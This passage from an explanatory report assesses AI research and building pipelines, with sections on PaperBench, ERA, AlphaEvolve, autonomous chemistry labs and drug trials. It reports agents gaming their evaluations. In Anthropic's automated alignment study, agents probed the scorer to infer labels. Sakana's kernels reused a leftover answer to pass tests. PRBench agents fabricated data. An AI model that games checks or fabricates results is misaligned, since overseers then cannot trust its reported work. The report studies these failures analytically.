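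Finally, language models compare the paper's description of its method with the code. Science One again scored highest. Rival systems often described something sophisticated, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when their code was a simple fixed rule. This is probably the most important of the four checks for a two-model pipeline, because a building model that works from the description would build the untested sophisticated solver, even though the reported score came from the simple rule.

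Science One also has safeguards while it works: it keeps the raw test outputs in a record that can't be edited, ties each factual claim to a file, and tones down any claim that goes beyond its evidence. With these safeguards, it still matched or beat human experts on all five problems.

Google designed both the audit and the system that came first in it, so the ranking is less informative than the method. The audit also relies on the opinion of language models to compare descriptions with code, and such opinion is the lowest tier in Ding and colleagues' ranking. All five problems come with an automatic score. An audit like this can catch a paper that misreports what its code did, but a paper can pass all four checks and still describe a method that works only on the benchmark.

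### Ideas before and after people try them

Sometimes the research model has produced only an idea, so there is no code to rerun. The obvious check is to ask experts whether the idea looks promising, and AI systems have done well on that test. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues had both specialists in language technology and a language model write research ideas. The model's system generated about 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers who didn't know where each idea came from rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the specialists'.

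The researchers then tested whether the good ratings would last. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each one an idea, from either a person or the model, to carry out. Reviewers scored the finished projects, and the researchers compared these scores with the ones the ideas had received before anyone carried them out.

The AI's ideas lost far more, as the figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) show:

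| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI's ideas scored higher on effectiveness than the human ones before anyone carried them out, 6.00 against 4.83. After people had carried them out, the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ones 4.78. That last difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared idea by idea, so the study establishes that the AI's ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse.

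The drop happened partly because reviewers of a written idea have to guess how the experiments will turn out, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results. But reviewers had to guess for both groups, and the human ideas held up much better, so the model may have been better at writing ideas that appealed to reviewers than at finding ones that worked. The study dates from June 2025, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models. Even if their ideas were better, reviewing written ideas would still be a weak check because reviewers would still have to guess the results.

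In a two-model pipeline, the building model can test an idea on a small scale with fairly little effort before anyone commits to a product, and the operator can use the outcome to decide whether to go ahead. The haulage company might run a proposed method on one depot's records for a week. The company should choose the depot and the week itself, because the research model could choose an easy trial for its own idea.

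### When two checkers make the same mistake

If half the claims that pass one check are false, adding a second check can help. Suppose the haulage company gives the 90 true and 90 false claims that passed to a second model, which also passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the two checks err independently, 81 true claims and nine false ones pass both, which raises the share of true claims from 50% to 90%.

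Now suppose that half of the 90 false survivors contain an error that the second model is also certain to miss. All 45 of those pass, along with a tenth of the other 45, or 4.5 on average. The company is left with 81 true claims and 49.5 false ones, so only 62% of the survivors are true. A third checker that misses the same errors lowers that share very slightly, because it rejects another tenth of the true claims but none of the 45 false claims that contain those errors.

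Different language models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often when they came from the same developer, shared an underlying architecture, or were individually more accurate. The link with accuracy is a problem for operators, who would naturally choose the most accurate models available. Using models from different companies should help, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

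*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. On questions that some models got wrong, an average of 87% of those models chose the same wrong answer. The majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about one question in seven the majority answer was wrong even though at least one model had the right one.

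The 87% can't simply replace the "half" in the haulage example. It describes which wrong answer the models chose once they had failed, while the example needs the chance that a second checker fails where the first did. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate agreement, because every model that doesn't know the answer can pick the same tempting wrong option. A checker can go wrong in many more ways on a flawed research report, though the report can contain a tempting error too.

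Agreement among models is occasionally a sign that they are right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study had answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed. When several models all reject the expected answer, it is worth having a person check the answer key.

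A company can't discover shared errors by testing its checkers one at a time. In the example, the second model could still pass 10% of all false claims, yet pass 55% of those the first wrongly passed. To find the overlap, the company has to give both models the same claims. It could plant 200 claims it knows to be false among the claims being checked. If the checks are independent, about two of the 200 should pass both. With the overlap in the example, about 11 would.

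The planted claims need to resemble the research model's real mistakes, but people can only plant the kinds of mistakes they have thought of. So the second check should work differently from the first where possible. If a language model has already read and approved the routing report, the company will probably learn more from a week's trial at one depot than from asking another language model to read it.

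## Turning a result into working software

Once the haulage company trusts its routing report, it can give the report to a building model and ask for a program. The building model works out from the report what the program must do, fills in whatever the report leaves out, and writes the code. It then runs the code on last year's deliveries and compares the saving with the 8% that the research model measured. If the figures match, it adapts the program to the company's vans, orders and computers.

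Filling in the gaps in the report is hard. The research model may have written that the search stops once the routes no longer improve, without saying how long to wait or how small an improvement counts. If the report leaves eight settings like this open, and each has three sensible values, then 3⁸, or 6,561, different programs fit the report, and they won't all save 8%. If the building model gets 5%, we can't tell from that number alone whether the code has a bug, a setting is bad or the original result was false. The model could also keep trying settings until it gets 8%, but the match would be poor evidence for the original result, because the model picked the settings to produce it.

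The last step has no reported figure to compare with. The research model worked from tidy records of finished deliveries, but the real program has to handle misspelt addresses and van breakdowns. Most published tests of building models measure only how well a model can rebuild a result, which is one part of making something people can use.

### PaperBench: 21% and 93%

The best-known of these tests is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). AI agents had to rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They could browse the web and read a page of clarifications from each paper's authors, but they couldn't use the original code. Each agent had to hand in code with a single script that would produce the results. The researchers ran that script on a fresh machine so they could tell real output from numbers an agent had typed in.

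An author of each paper helped divide the job into small requirements for grading, 8,316 in all. Some cover whether the code looks right, some whether it ran, and some whether its output agrees with the paper. A language model marks each one as pass or fail, and the score is a weighted average. The best agent in the main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0% in April 2025. Most of the other models often stopped early, with a message that they were finished or stuck. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours.

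In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team reported a PaperBench score of 93.0 for its open-weight model Qwen3.8-Max. A note under the results states that the team used "Code-Dev mode", a cheaper version of the test that grades only whether the code looks right and doesn't require running it or comparing its output with the paper. The score therefore can't be compared directly with scores from the full test.

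| Who | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025 | Full | 21.0% |
| o1, 2025, unable to stop early | Full | 24.4% |
| o1, 2025, unable to stop early | Code only | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, 2026 | Code only | 93.0% |
| People, best of three attempts, 2025 | Full, three papers | 41.4% |
| o1, 2025, same three papers | Full, three papers | 26.6% |

The fairer comparison is between 43.4% and 93.0%, still a very large gain in 16 months. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the two teams used different models as graders. The newer models may also have seen the original code in training, since most of it is online.

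Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results that predicts the full score as 0.45 times the code-only score, plus 5 points. For Qwen3.8-Max that gives about 47%, but this estimate is little better than a guess. The code-only score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in o1's full scores (the correlation was 0.48, and 0.48² ≈ 0.23), and o1 is a much weaker model than Qwen3.8-Max.

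The human baseline is small. Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers, and were free to use ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. The 41.4% is the average of the best attempts at three of those papers after 48 hours of work, so one harder paper could have changed the average a lot. The model o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. No one tested people on the code-only version, so Qwen's 93% can't be compared directly with the human score.

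### When the output has to match

Later tests show how much the missing steps matter. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the calculations in 30 physics papers. The best agent scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the code and 21% for matching the data. No agent reproduced any paper to the required standard of more than 90% on every measure. Some made up data to give their files the right format.

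Those agents used models from early 2026. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October on 93 tasks, from antenna design to chemistry. Each agent had to rebuild an experiment in the simulation software that specialists use. The researchers deleted the agent's output, reran its work from scratch and graded only the new output. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 13 full reproductions, while Qwen3.8-Max managed five. For 71 of the tasks, none of the ten systems produced a full reproduction.

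The agents were usually better at setting up and running a simulation than at showing that its output supported the paper's claim. Agents scored at least 80% on both setting up and running in 304 attempts, but only 53 of those attempts counted as full reproductions. On a task involving a component that passes light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for supporting the claim. Average scores also varied widely by subject, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, so an operator should look for results in their own field.

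A model can do much better on a single well-chosen paper. According to the technology news site The Decoder (2026), Qwen's team gave the model a paper on choosing training data, with no starter code. In about five days it wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six main results. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The reproduction is impressive, but the improvement amounts to less than one extra problem solved on average. A model that tries 18 ideas will probably find one that looks slightly better by luck.

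### A research agent's ideas in Google's software

Google has tried something very close to a two-model pipeline. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes scientific programs. A person supplies a problem, some data and a way to score the answers. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs it and records the score. ERA then picks one of the programs written so far, asks the model to rewrite it, and repeats the process, building up a tree of versions. Each time, it picks the program *u* with the highest value of

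rank(*u*) + *c* × (1/*T*) × √*N* / (1 + *V*(*u*)).

Here *T* is the number of programs so far, *V*(*u*) is the number of visits to *u* and its descendants, *N* is the sum of these counts over all programs, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours less-visited programs. The rank favours programs that score well, and the other term is a bonus for programs with few visits. Suppose *T* is 100, *N* is 400, *c* is 1 and ranks run from 0 to 1. A program with one visit gets a bonus of 0.10 and one with 19 visits gets 0.01, so ERA would pick the less-visited program even if it ranked eight places lower. This lets the search return to other programs when one line stops improving. Scores usually stop rising after 300 to 1,000 programs.

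The model can also follow an idea supplied as text. In one experiment, some of the ideas came from two research agents: Gemini Deep Research, which searches the literature, and AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses. These agents acted as the research models and ERA as the building model. Between the two stages, people filtered the proposals by hand and removed one, and Gemini then rewrote the rest in a standard format.

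The task was to combine different laboratories' measurements of gene activity in single cells, removing differences caused by the laboratories while keeping the biological ones. The researchers counted how many of ERA's programs beat every published method on a public leaderboard.

| Source of the idea | Programs | Beat the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Ten existing methods, and one run with no idea | 11 | 6 |
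| Pairs of those 11 combined | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |

Five of the research agents' 21 ideas (24%) led to software that beat the leaderboard, so the pipeline worked. But the success rate was 53% for the other 66 programs, nearly all of which started from methods that people had invented. The gap is uncertain because there were only 21 ideas, and both agents have probably improved since. Still, an operator who has published methods to draw on may do better to start by asking a building model to implement and combine them than by asking a research model for new ones.

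The best program followed a published method and scored 14% higher than the best existing entry. Part of its gain came from a step that ERA took from a different method. The researchers found this by changing that step in both ERA's program and the original and comparing the scores. Without such a test, an operator might credit the research model's idea with an improvement that the building model added.

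ERA has since been tested on outcomes that it couldn't tune itself to. In the original study it forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions for a season that was already over, with an average error of 26, against 29 for the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In November 2025 Google began submitting weekly forecasts before the outcomes were known, initially for flu and later also for COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV. Google Research (2026) reported that by April the flu and COVID-19 forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) ranks Google first for average accuracy over the season on all three diseases. The professor who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards is a consultant to Google's project, but the forecasts were scored against hospital admissions, which neither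 the professor nor Google could change.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

AlphaEvolve, the coding agent that improved FM Logistic's routes, is most established in daily use at Google, which built it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that one of the agent's scheduling rules had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The rule is short, readable code, so engineers can understand and debug it. The agent also proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, and Google required checks that the circuit still worked correctly before accepting the change.

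AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by about 19%, so it must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is still worth having on such a large computing bill, but an operator who read only the 23% figure would expect a much larger saving.

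A year later Google DeepMind added that the agent had reduced "write amplification" in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data the system writes to storage for each unit a user asks it to save. The agent also took two days to find better rules for managing temporary storage, a job that had previously taken people months. All these figures come from Google, but Google pays for the computers, so it has a good reason to notice if an algorithm saves nothing.

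People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide it to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to generate about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers usually ran a small trial, checked the results on data that the agent hadn't optimised for, and investigated why those results lagged behind the optimised score.

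### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Whether a method works beyond the data it was developed on matters even more when agents choose the method themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced agents that propose ideas for making AI systems behave as intended, write the code and run the experiments. Their problem was to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one that makes mistakes. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

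(accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75 because it closes three quarters of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

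The agents developed their methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer. The researchers then tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding problems. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tested one method at full scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers suspect that they extracted too weak a signal from the larger model. The method they tested had scored 0.78 in the small experiments, and the method that scored 0.97 hasn't been tested at full scale. One trial doesn't show that such methods can't scale up, but the researchers don't yet have evidence that they can.

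The agents also cheated. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they picked the five examples they were least sure of, changed one answer at a time, and worked out the correct labels from whether the score rose. On coding problems, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and fixing them led the agents to find others. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited quirks of the data even worked on the separate, harder questions meant to expose them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

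In August Anthropic reported better results from a later study. It said that its agents had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, and that the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's behaviour and the safety target, while human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. The 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each. These methods clearly work better in new settings than the earlier ones did, but a test on a model 4.7 times the size of a small one doesn't show that they would work in full-scale training.

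### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster kernels for graphics chips. Sakana claimed that many of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Outside programmers who tried the code soon found that one kernel, listed as about 150 times faster, was about three times slower.

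The fault was in the test, which ran the standard kernel, then the new one, and compared their outputs. In some cases the new kernel's output went into memory that still held the standard kernel's answer. A kernel could then skip most of the calculation, leave the old answer in place, and pass. Skipping the work also made it extremely fast. When a programmer ran the new kernel first, it had no answer to reuse and failed.

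Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the test and said it would correct its results. The search kept whichever programs scored best, and a program that avoids the work will outscore one that does it, so the exploit didn't require any intention to deceive. More searching makes such exploits more likely because it gives the system more chances to find a fault in the test. Ordinary checking of the code might also have missed the error, since the kernel looked like a plausible attempt and the error appeared only when the test and the kernel ran together.

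### Faster algorithms that save no time

A model that builds software from research can also start from a true result, implement it correctly and still produce nothing useful. OpenAI's algorithms of October 2026 compute the Fourier transform and multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of samples or digits. Many experts had believed that multiplication could not be done in fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The company's November theorem improved the Fourier transform further.

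Whether the November method saves time depends on its overhead. If each operation carries four times the overhead of the old method, the new method breaks even at about 65,000 samples, but with six times the overhead, it breaks even only at nearly 70 billion. Small constants that a mathematician can ignore therefore determine whether the method is useful in practice.

In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method for multiplying two *n*-digit whole numbers in on the order of *n* log *n* steps, but their proof applies its main technique only to numbers with more than 2 to the power 1729¹² binary digits, which no computer could store. Programs use older methods that are slower in theory but much faster on numbers of ordinary size. A slight improvement on *n* log *n* would not make these programs faster unless its overhead were also small.

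Vitalik, Cook and Maier's writing on such algorithms gives little reason to expect a practical gain so far. Someone may yet find a simpler version with less overhead. Until then, if an operator asks a building model to turn the theorem into a faster program, the model probably can't do so honestly. If it reports a large speed-up on a million samples, it may have used a different method without saying so, or exploited a fault in the timer.

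### Telling a working program from one that passes its tests

A working program reproduces its results on a clean machine with the old output files deleted. The operator should run this test without help from the model that wrote the program, because the program may appear to work only because it uses a saved answer or a file that exists only on the original machine.

The operator can check whether an improvement is genuine by making changes that shouldn't matter much, such as running the new program before the old one, filling the memory with random numbers first, or changing the random seed. The improvement may vary a little even if it is genuine, but it may disappear if it depends on a fault in the test.

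Simple arithmetic will show that some claims are impossible. If a chip can read two terabytes of data a second, a program that has to read four gigabytes needs at least two milliseconds. If the test reports a tenth of a millisecond, the program isn't reading all its data.

It is a good sign if someone can identify the part of the program that produces the gain and show that the gain disappears without it. This test also shows whether the research model's idea contributed to the gain. If the saving stays at 8% after an engineer removes the new routing method, the software is still useful, but something else produced the saving, and the company should stop relying on the research model's report.

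The most convincing evidence comes from events that happened after the program was finished. Google's hospital forecasts have passed a test like this, and the haulage company can set one up cheaply. It could randomly choose the days on which each depot uses the new routes or the old ones, and record fuel use and drivers' hours. The model that built the program can't have fitted it to deliveries that hadn't been ordered yet, and the drivers' hours will include time spent looking for a parcel behind forty others.

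## Turning a result into a material, a reaction or a drug

Suppose the haulage company's research model now proposes a chemical additive that would make the batteries in its electric vans last longer. The building model can't test the additive on last year's delivery records, so a person or a robot has to obtain it, mix it into the battery fluid, assemble some cells, and charge and discharge them for weeks.

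*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that a system can generate and score huge numbers of candidates in mathematics or software because checking each one takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine and battery research, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Suppose one in ten of the proposed additives works, and a cell test passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the useless ones because the cells vary. An additive that passes once has a 31% chance of working. A second pass raises the chance to 64%, and a third to 88%. If each test takes two months, the company has waited half a year by then, and the additive still might not work. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent, which they won't be if all the cells contain fluid from the same contaminated bottle.

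### Skills that nobody wrote down

A published method may tell chemists to add a liquid slowly without saying how slowly, because the people who wrote it had learned by watching someone else. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone. A research model that has learned chemistry from papers lacks what those papers leave out, and so does a building model that works from the research model's report.

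Automation exposes some of these gaps. At A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, the researchers had to rig up a fake finger so that the robots could start one of the machines (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). No protocol would have mentioned the need for one. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the robots can't always recover, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed.

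### One turn of the loop

Suppose an autonomous laboratory is looking for a solid that conducts lithium ions well enough to use in a battery. It starts with a hypothesis, for example that a certain compound of lithium, phosphorus and oxygen would be stable and would conduct the ions. Its software then writes a protocol specifying the starting powders, their amounts, and the oven temperature and baking time. Robots weigh, mix and bake the powders.

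Next, an X-ray instrument records how the product scatters X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged, and another instrument measures how well the product conducts. The software must work out from these readings which compound the robots made and how pure it is. It then chooses the next experiment, perhaps the same compound at a higher temperature, and the loop starts again.

Failure is hard to interpret. If the product isn't the intended compound, the hypothesis may be false, or the compound may be stable and the oven too cool. A system that rejects hypotheses too soon will discard good ideas, but if it always attributes failure to the protocol, it will keep repeating failed experiments indefinitely.

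The loop works best when one clear number can measure an experiment's success. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. The result could be judged by cost, without any debate about whether the protein was new. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that after two months and more than 36,000 tests, the cost was about 40% below an earlier benchmark from a Stanford laboratory.

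### A-Lab's disputed compounds

A-Lab's first famous result depended on a harder interpretation. In 2023 a Google system predicted 2.2 million new crystals, far more than anyone could make, and such predictions can fail in the laboratory. Helix (2026) describes a later project in which a team removed compounds with rare or toxic elements from another AI system's predictions, picked six to make, and reported one new crystal.

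A-Lab was meant to speed up the making of predicted materials. Its researchers took targets from large computed databases, including Google DeepMind's, and ran the robots for 17 days. Their paper in *Nature* reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. A second system had thus made materials that an AI-assisted search had predicted.

Other chemists soon disputed whether the compounds were new and whether they had been identified correctly. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. One of their objections was that the software that interpreted the X-ray patterns was not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised.

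Their other objection concerned disorder. The database predicted crystals in which each element has its own set of positions. In a real oven, two metals such as iron and magnesium often scatter at random over both sets. The result may be a mixture that chemists have known for decades, and its X-ray pattern can look much like that of the predicted crystal. A program that checks only how well the pattern fits the prediction may therefore report a success.

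Sisson reports that *Nature* later corrected the paper. *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), a news article from December 2026, gives the tally as 36 of 57, presumably the corrected figure. Whatever the count, the robots did mix and bake dozens of compounds with little help. The weakest step was identifying what they had made. An error there is worse than a failed synthesis because the system records it as a success, and anyone who builds on the record will be using a known material they believe is new.

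A-Lab is still operating and now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People choose the direction of the research and decide what to test next.

### OpenAI's model and a stubborn reaction

A new reaction is easier to check than a new crystal, because chemists usually know what the product should be and can measure how much of it they get. In 2026 Molecule.one ran two reaction projects, one with OpenAI and one with Google. Both came close to a two-model pipeline, with a general-purpose model proposing the chemistry and Molecule.one's own system, Maria, turning the proposal into detailed instructions for a robotic laboratory.

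The first project concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds, which are found in many medicines. The reaction works poorly with primary sulfonamides, a family of molecules drug chemists often want to use. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test.

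One of the four suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, comparing ten oxidants on many pairs of starting materials. With TEMPO, the mean yield (the share of the possible product that a reaction makes) rose by about half, from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. A typical reaction still wasted most of its starting material. The system also found that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well, which is useful because the reaction needs the additive in bulk.

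The robots worked with drops of a few microlitres, and such small volumes can produce effects that don't occur in a flask. So chemists repeated 14 pairs by hand at normal laboratory scale. TEMPO raised the yield for 11 and more than doubled it for eight. If TEMPO had no effect and each pair were equally likely to improve or not, 11 or more would improve only about 3% of the time. The chemists chose the pairs to be representative rather than at random, but the result agrees with thousands of smaller tests.

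People did more than the phrase "near-autonomous" suggests. *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, by the project's leader at Molecule.one (who writes as sjastrzebski), explains that chemists supplied the broad research directions and steered the model after each of three phases. After the first, for example, they told it to keep the same starting materials. They also prepared the reagents, wrote the paper, and stopped the system from using a solvent that might have reacted with the stronger oxidants.

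The model had predicted that TEMPO probably wouldn't raise yields. It proposed TEMPO mainly to learn how the reaction works, and sjastrzebski thinks it would probably have dropped the idea if it could run only a few experiments. Cheap experiments can therefore make up for a research model's poor judgement, at least where a robot can run 5,000 of them in a round. A company that can afford only six experiments is less able to compensate in this way.

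The project took three months, but robot time wasn't the main constraint. The laboratory was already running 12,000 reactions a week in 2025, according to Molecule.one (2025). At that rate, the project's 10,080 reactions would take less than a week.

Four outside chemists reviewed the paper and judged the result to be new, but they didn't repeat the experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that independent laboratories still have to reproduce the result, which they can try to do by following the published protocols. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, Molecule.one has no plan to release the raw data from the robotic screen, so outsiders can't check how the company got from 10,080 measurements to its averages.

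### Google's model and two incompatible ingredients

The second project was quicker and went wrong in a more instructive way. On 2 October 2026 the researchers asked Google's Gemini 4 and Maria for a new single-vessel reaction. Within three days the models had a plan to join two common building blocks through a nitrogen atom and then remove the nitrogen, leaving the carbon atoms bonded directly. Сизов gives the fullest account of the project.

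The new step was to combine the reactions in one vessel, so that a chemist does not have to purify the product between them. Chemistry World reports that the chemist Mark Levin's team in Chicago had already developed a reagent that deletes the nitrogen atom from a wide range of molecules.

On 12 October Maria took half an hour to plan 384 experiments, and chemists adjusted the plan. Robots ran the experiments two days later, and the analysis took another six days. The reactions produced some promising intermediates, but in almost all of them the nitrogen stayed where it was. Chemists then ran tests by hand and found that two of the starting ingredients, present in nearly every experiment, were incompatible. Neither the chemists nor the models had noticed this beforehand.

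Nearly all of the 384 experiments contained an ingredient that kept the reaction from working, so the other variations between them couldn't matter. Running ten times as many like them would have cost ten times as much and given the same answer. One experiment without the ingredient worked, which gave the chemists a clue. After further tests of their own, they told the models to replace the ingredient. In the next batch 37 of 96 reactions worked, and in one of the last runs six of seven did.

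By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives the total time as 31 days. The bad plate took up more than a week of that. According to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, most of the products are missing from two large catalogues of compounds that chemists can order. The reaction could therefore give drug designers new molecules to test, though this doesn't show that any of them are useful.

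The researchers also reported that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited. Such errors may never show up in the yields, because a reaction can work for reasons other than those in the proposal, but they do affect what someone should try next. It is also worth running a handful of varied reactions by hand before filling the robot's trays. Doing so might have exposed the incompatibility behind the failed plate in a day or two.

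### The yeast laboratory at Chalmers

Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has rebuilt the robot scientist Eve around language models and automated reasoning. The researchers gave the system the genome of brewer's yeast, an account of its metabolism, and earlier studies. The system then proposed questions, recommended experiments, judged the outcomes and revised its ideas (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

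The primary paper, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, reports two examples. Glutamate, a common amino acid, made the compound spermine more harmful to the yeast's growth. The substance aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid. Automated cultures, in which instruments tracked the yeast's growth, and measurements of the chemicals in the cells confirmed these effects.

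The model's prediction doesn't influence whether the yeast grows, but the same laboratory proposed the effects and tested them, so a fault in its equipment could have affected every culture. The system logs each hypothesis with its experiments and data, which would help an outside group repeat the work.

King and co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems to take over routine cycles of proposing and testing, while people set priorities, interpret the wider meaning and oversee the ethics. The two findings are routine results of this sort, small facts about yeast that biologists need in large numbers but seldom have time to look for. Neither is close to being a product.

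### Rentosertib, from target to patients

To design a drug, researchers usually need a target, a molecule in the body for the drug to act on, and then a compound that acts on it. AI systems now help with both. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, describes a system called OriGene that found one new target for liver cancer and one for colorectal cancer, which researchers then confirmed in material derived from patients. Google's laboratory agents have found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets, according to Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. But a compound can bind tightly to its target and still not help the patient, because the target may not drive the disease.

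Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further than most AI-designed drugs. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One of the company's AI systems, PandaOmics, searched biological data and papers and identified the protein TNIK as the target. Another, Chemistry42, generated molecules that might block TNIK. People chose some of these molecules, made them, and tested them in cells and animals.

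In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. The trial's main aim was to test safety. In the three drug groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Serious events that doctors attributed to treatment were uncommon, though some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

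The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Among the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose, 60 milligrams, this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9. Among the 17 on placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres, with an interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6.

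The difference is about 119 millilitres, which would matter a great deal to patients if it lasted. But the uncertainty, roughly calculated from the two intervals, is about 130 millilitres either way, so the true difference could be nearly 250 or slightly below zero. The 60-milligram group also did best of three, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the real effect. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

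A phase 2a trial is meant to show whether a larger trial is worth running, and these figures justified one. When the results appeared in June 2025, Insilico was also running a phase 2a trial in the United States. Regulators normally want a trial with hundreds of patients, lasting around a year, before they approve such a drug.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

One drug can't show whether AI improves the chances of success in trials. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished each trial phase by the end of 2023. The usual success rates in the table come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, and cover 2011 to 2020.

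| Phase | What it mainly tests | AI-discovered drugs | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
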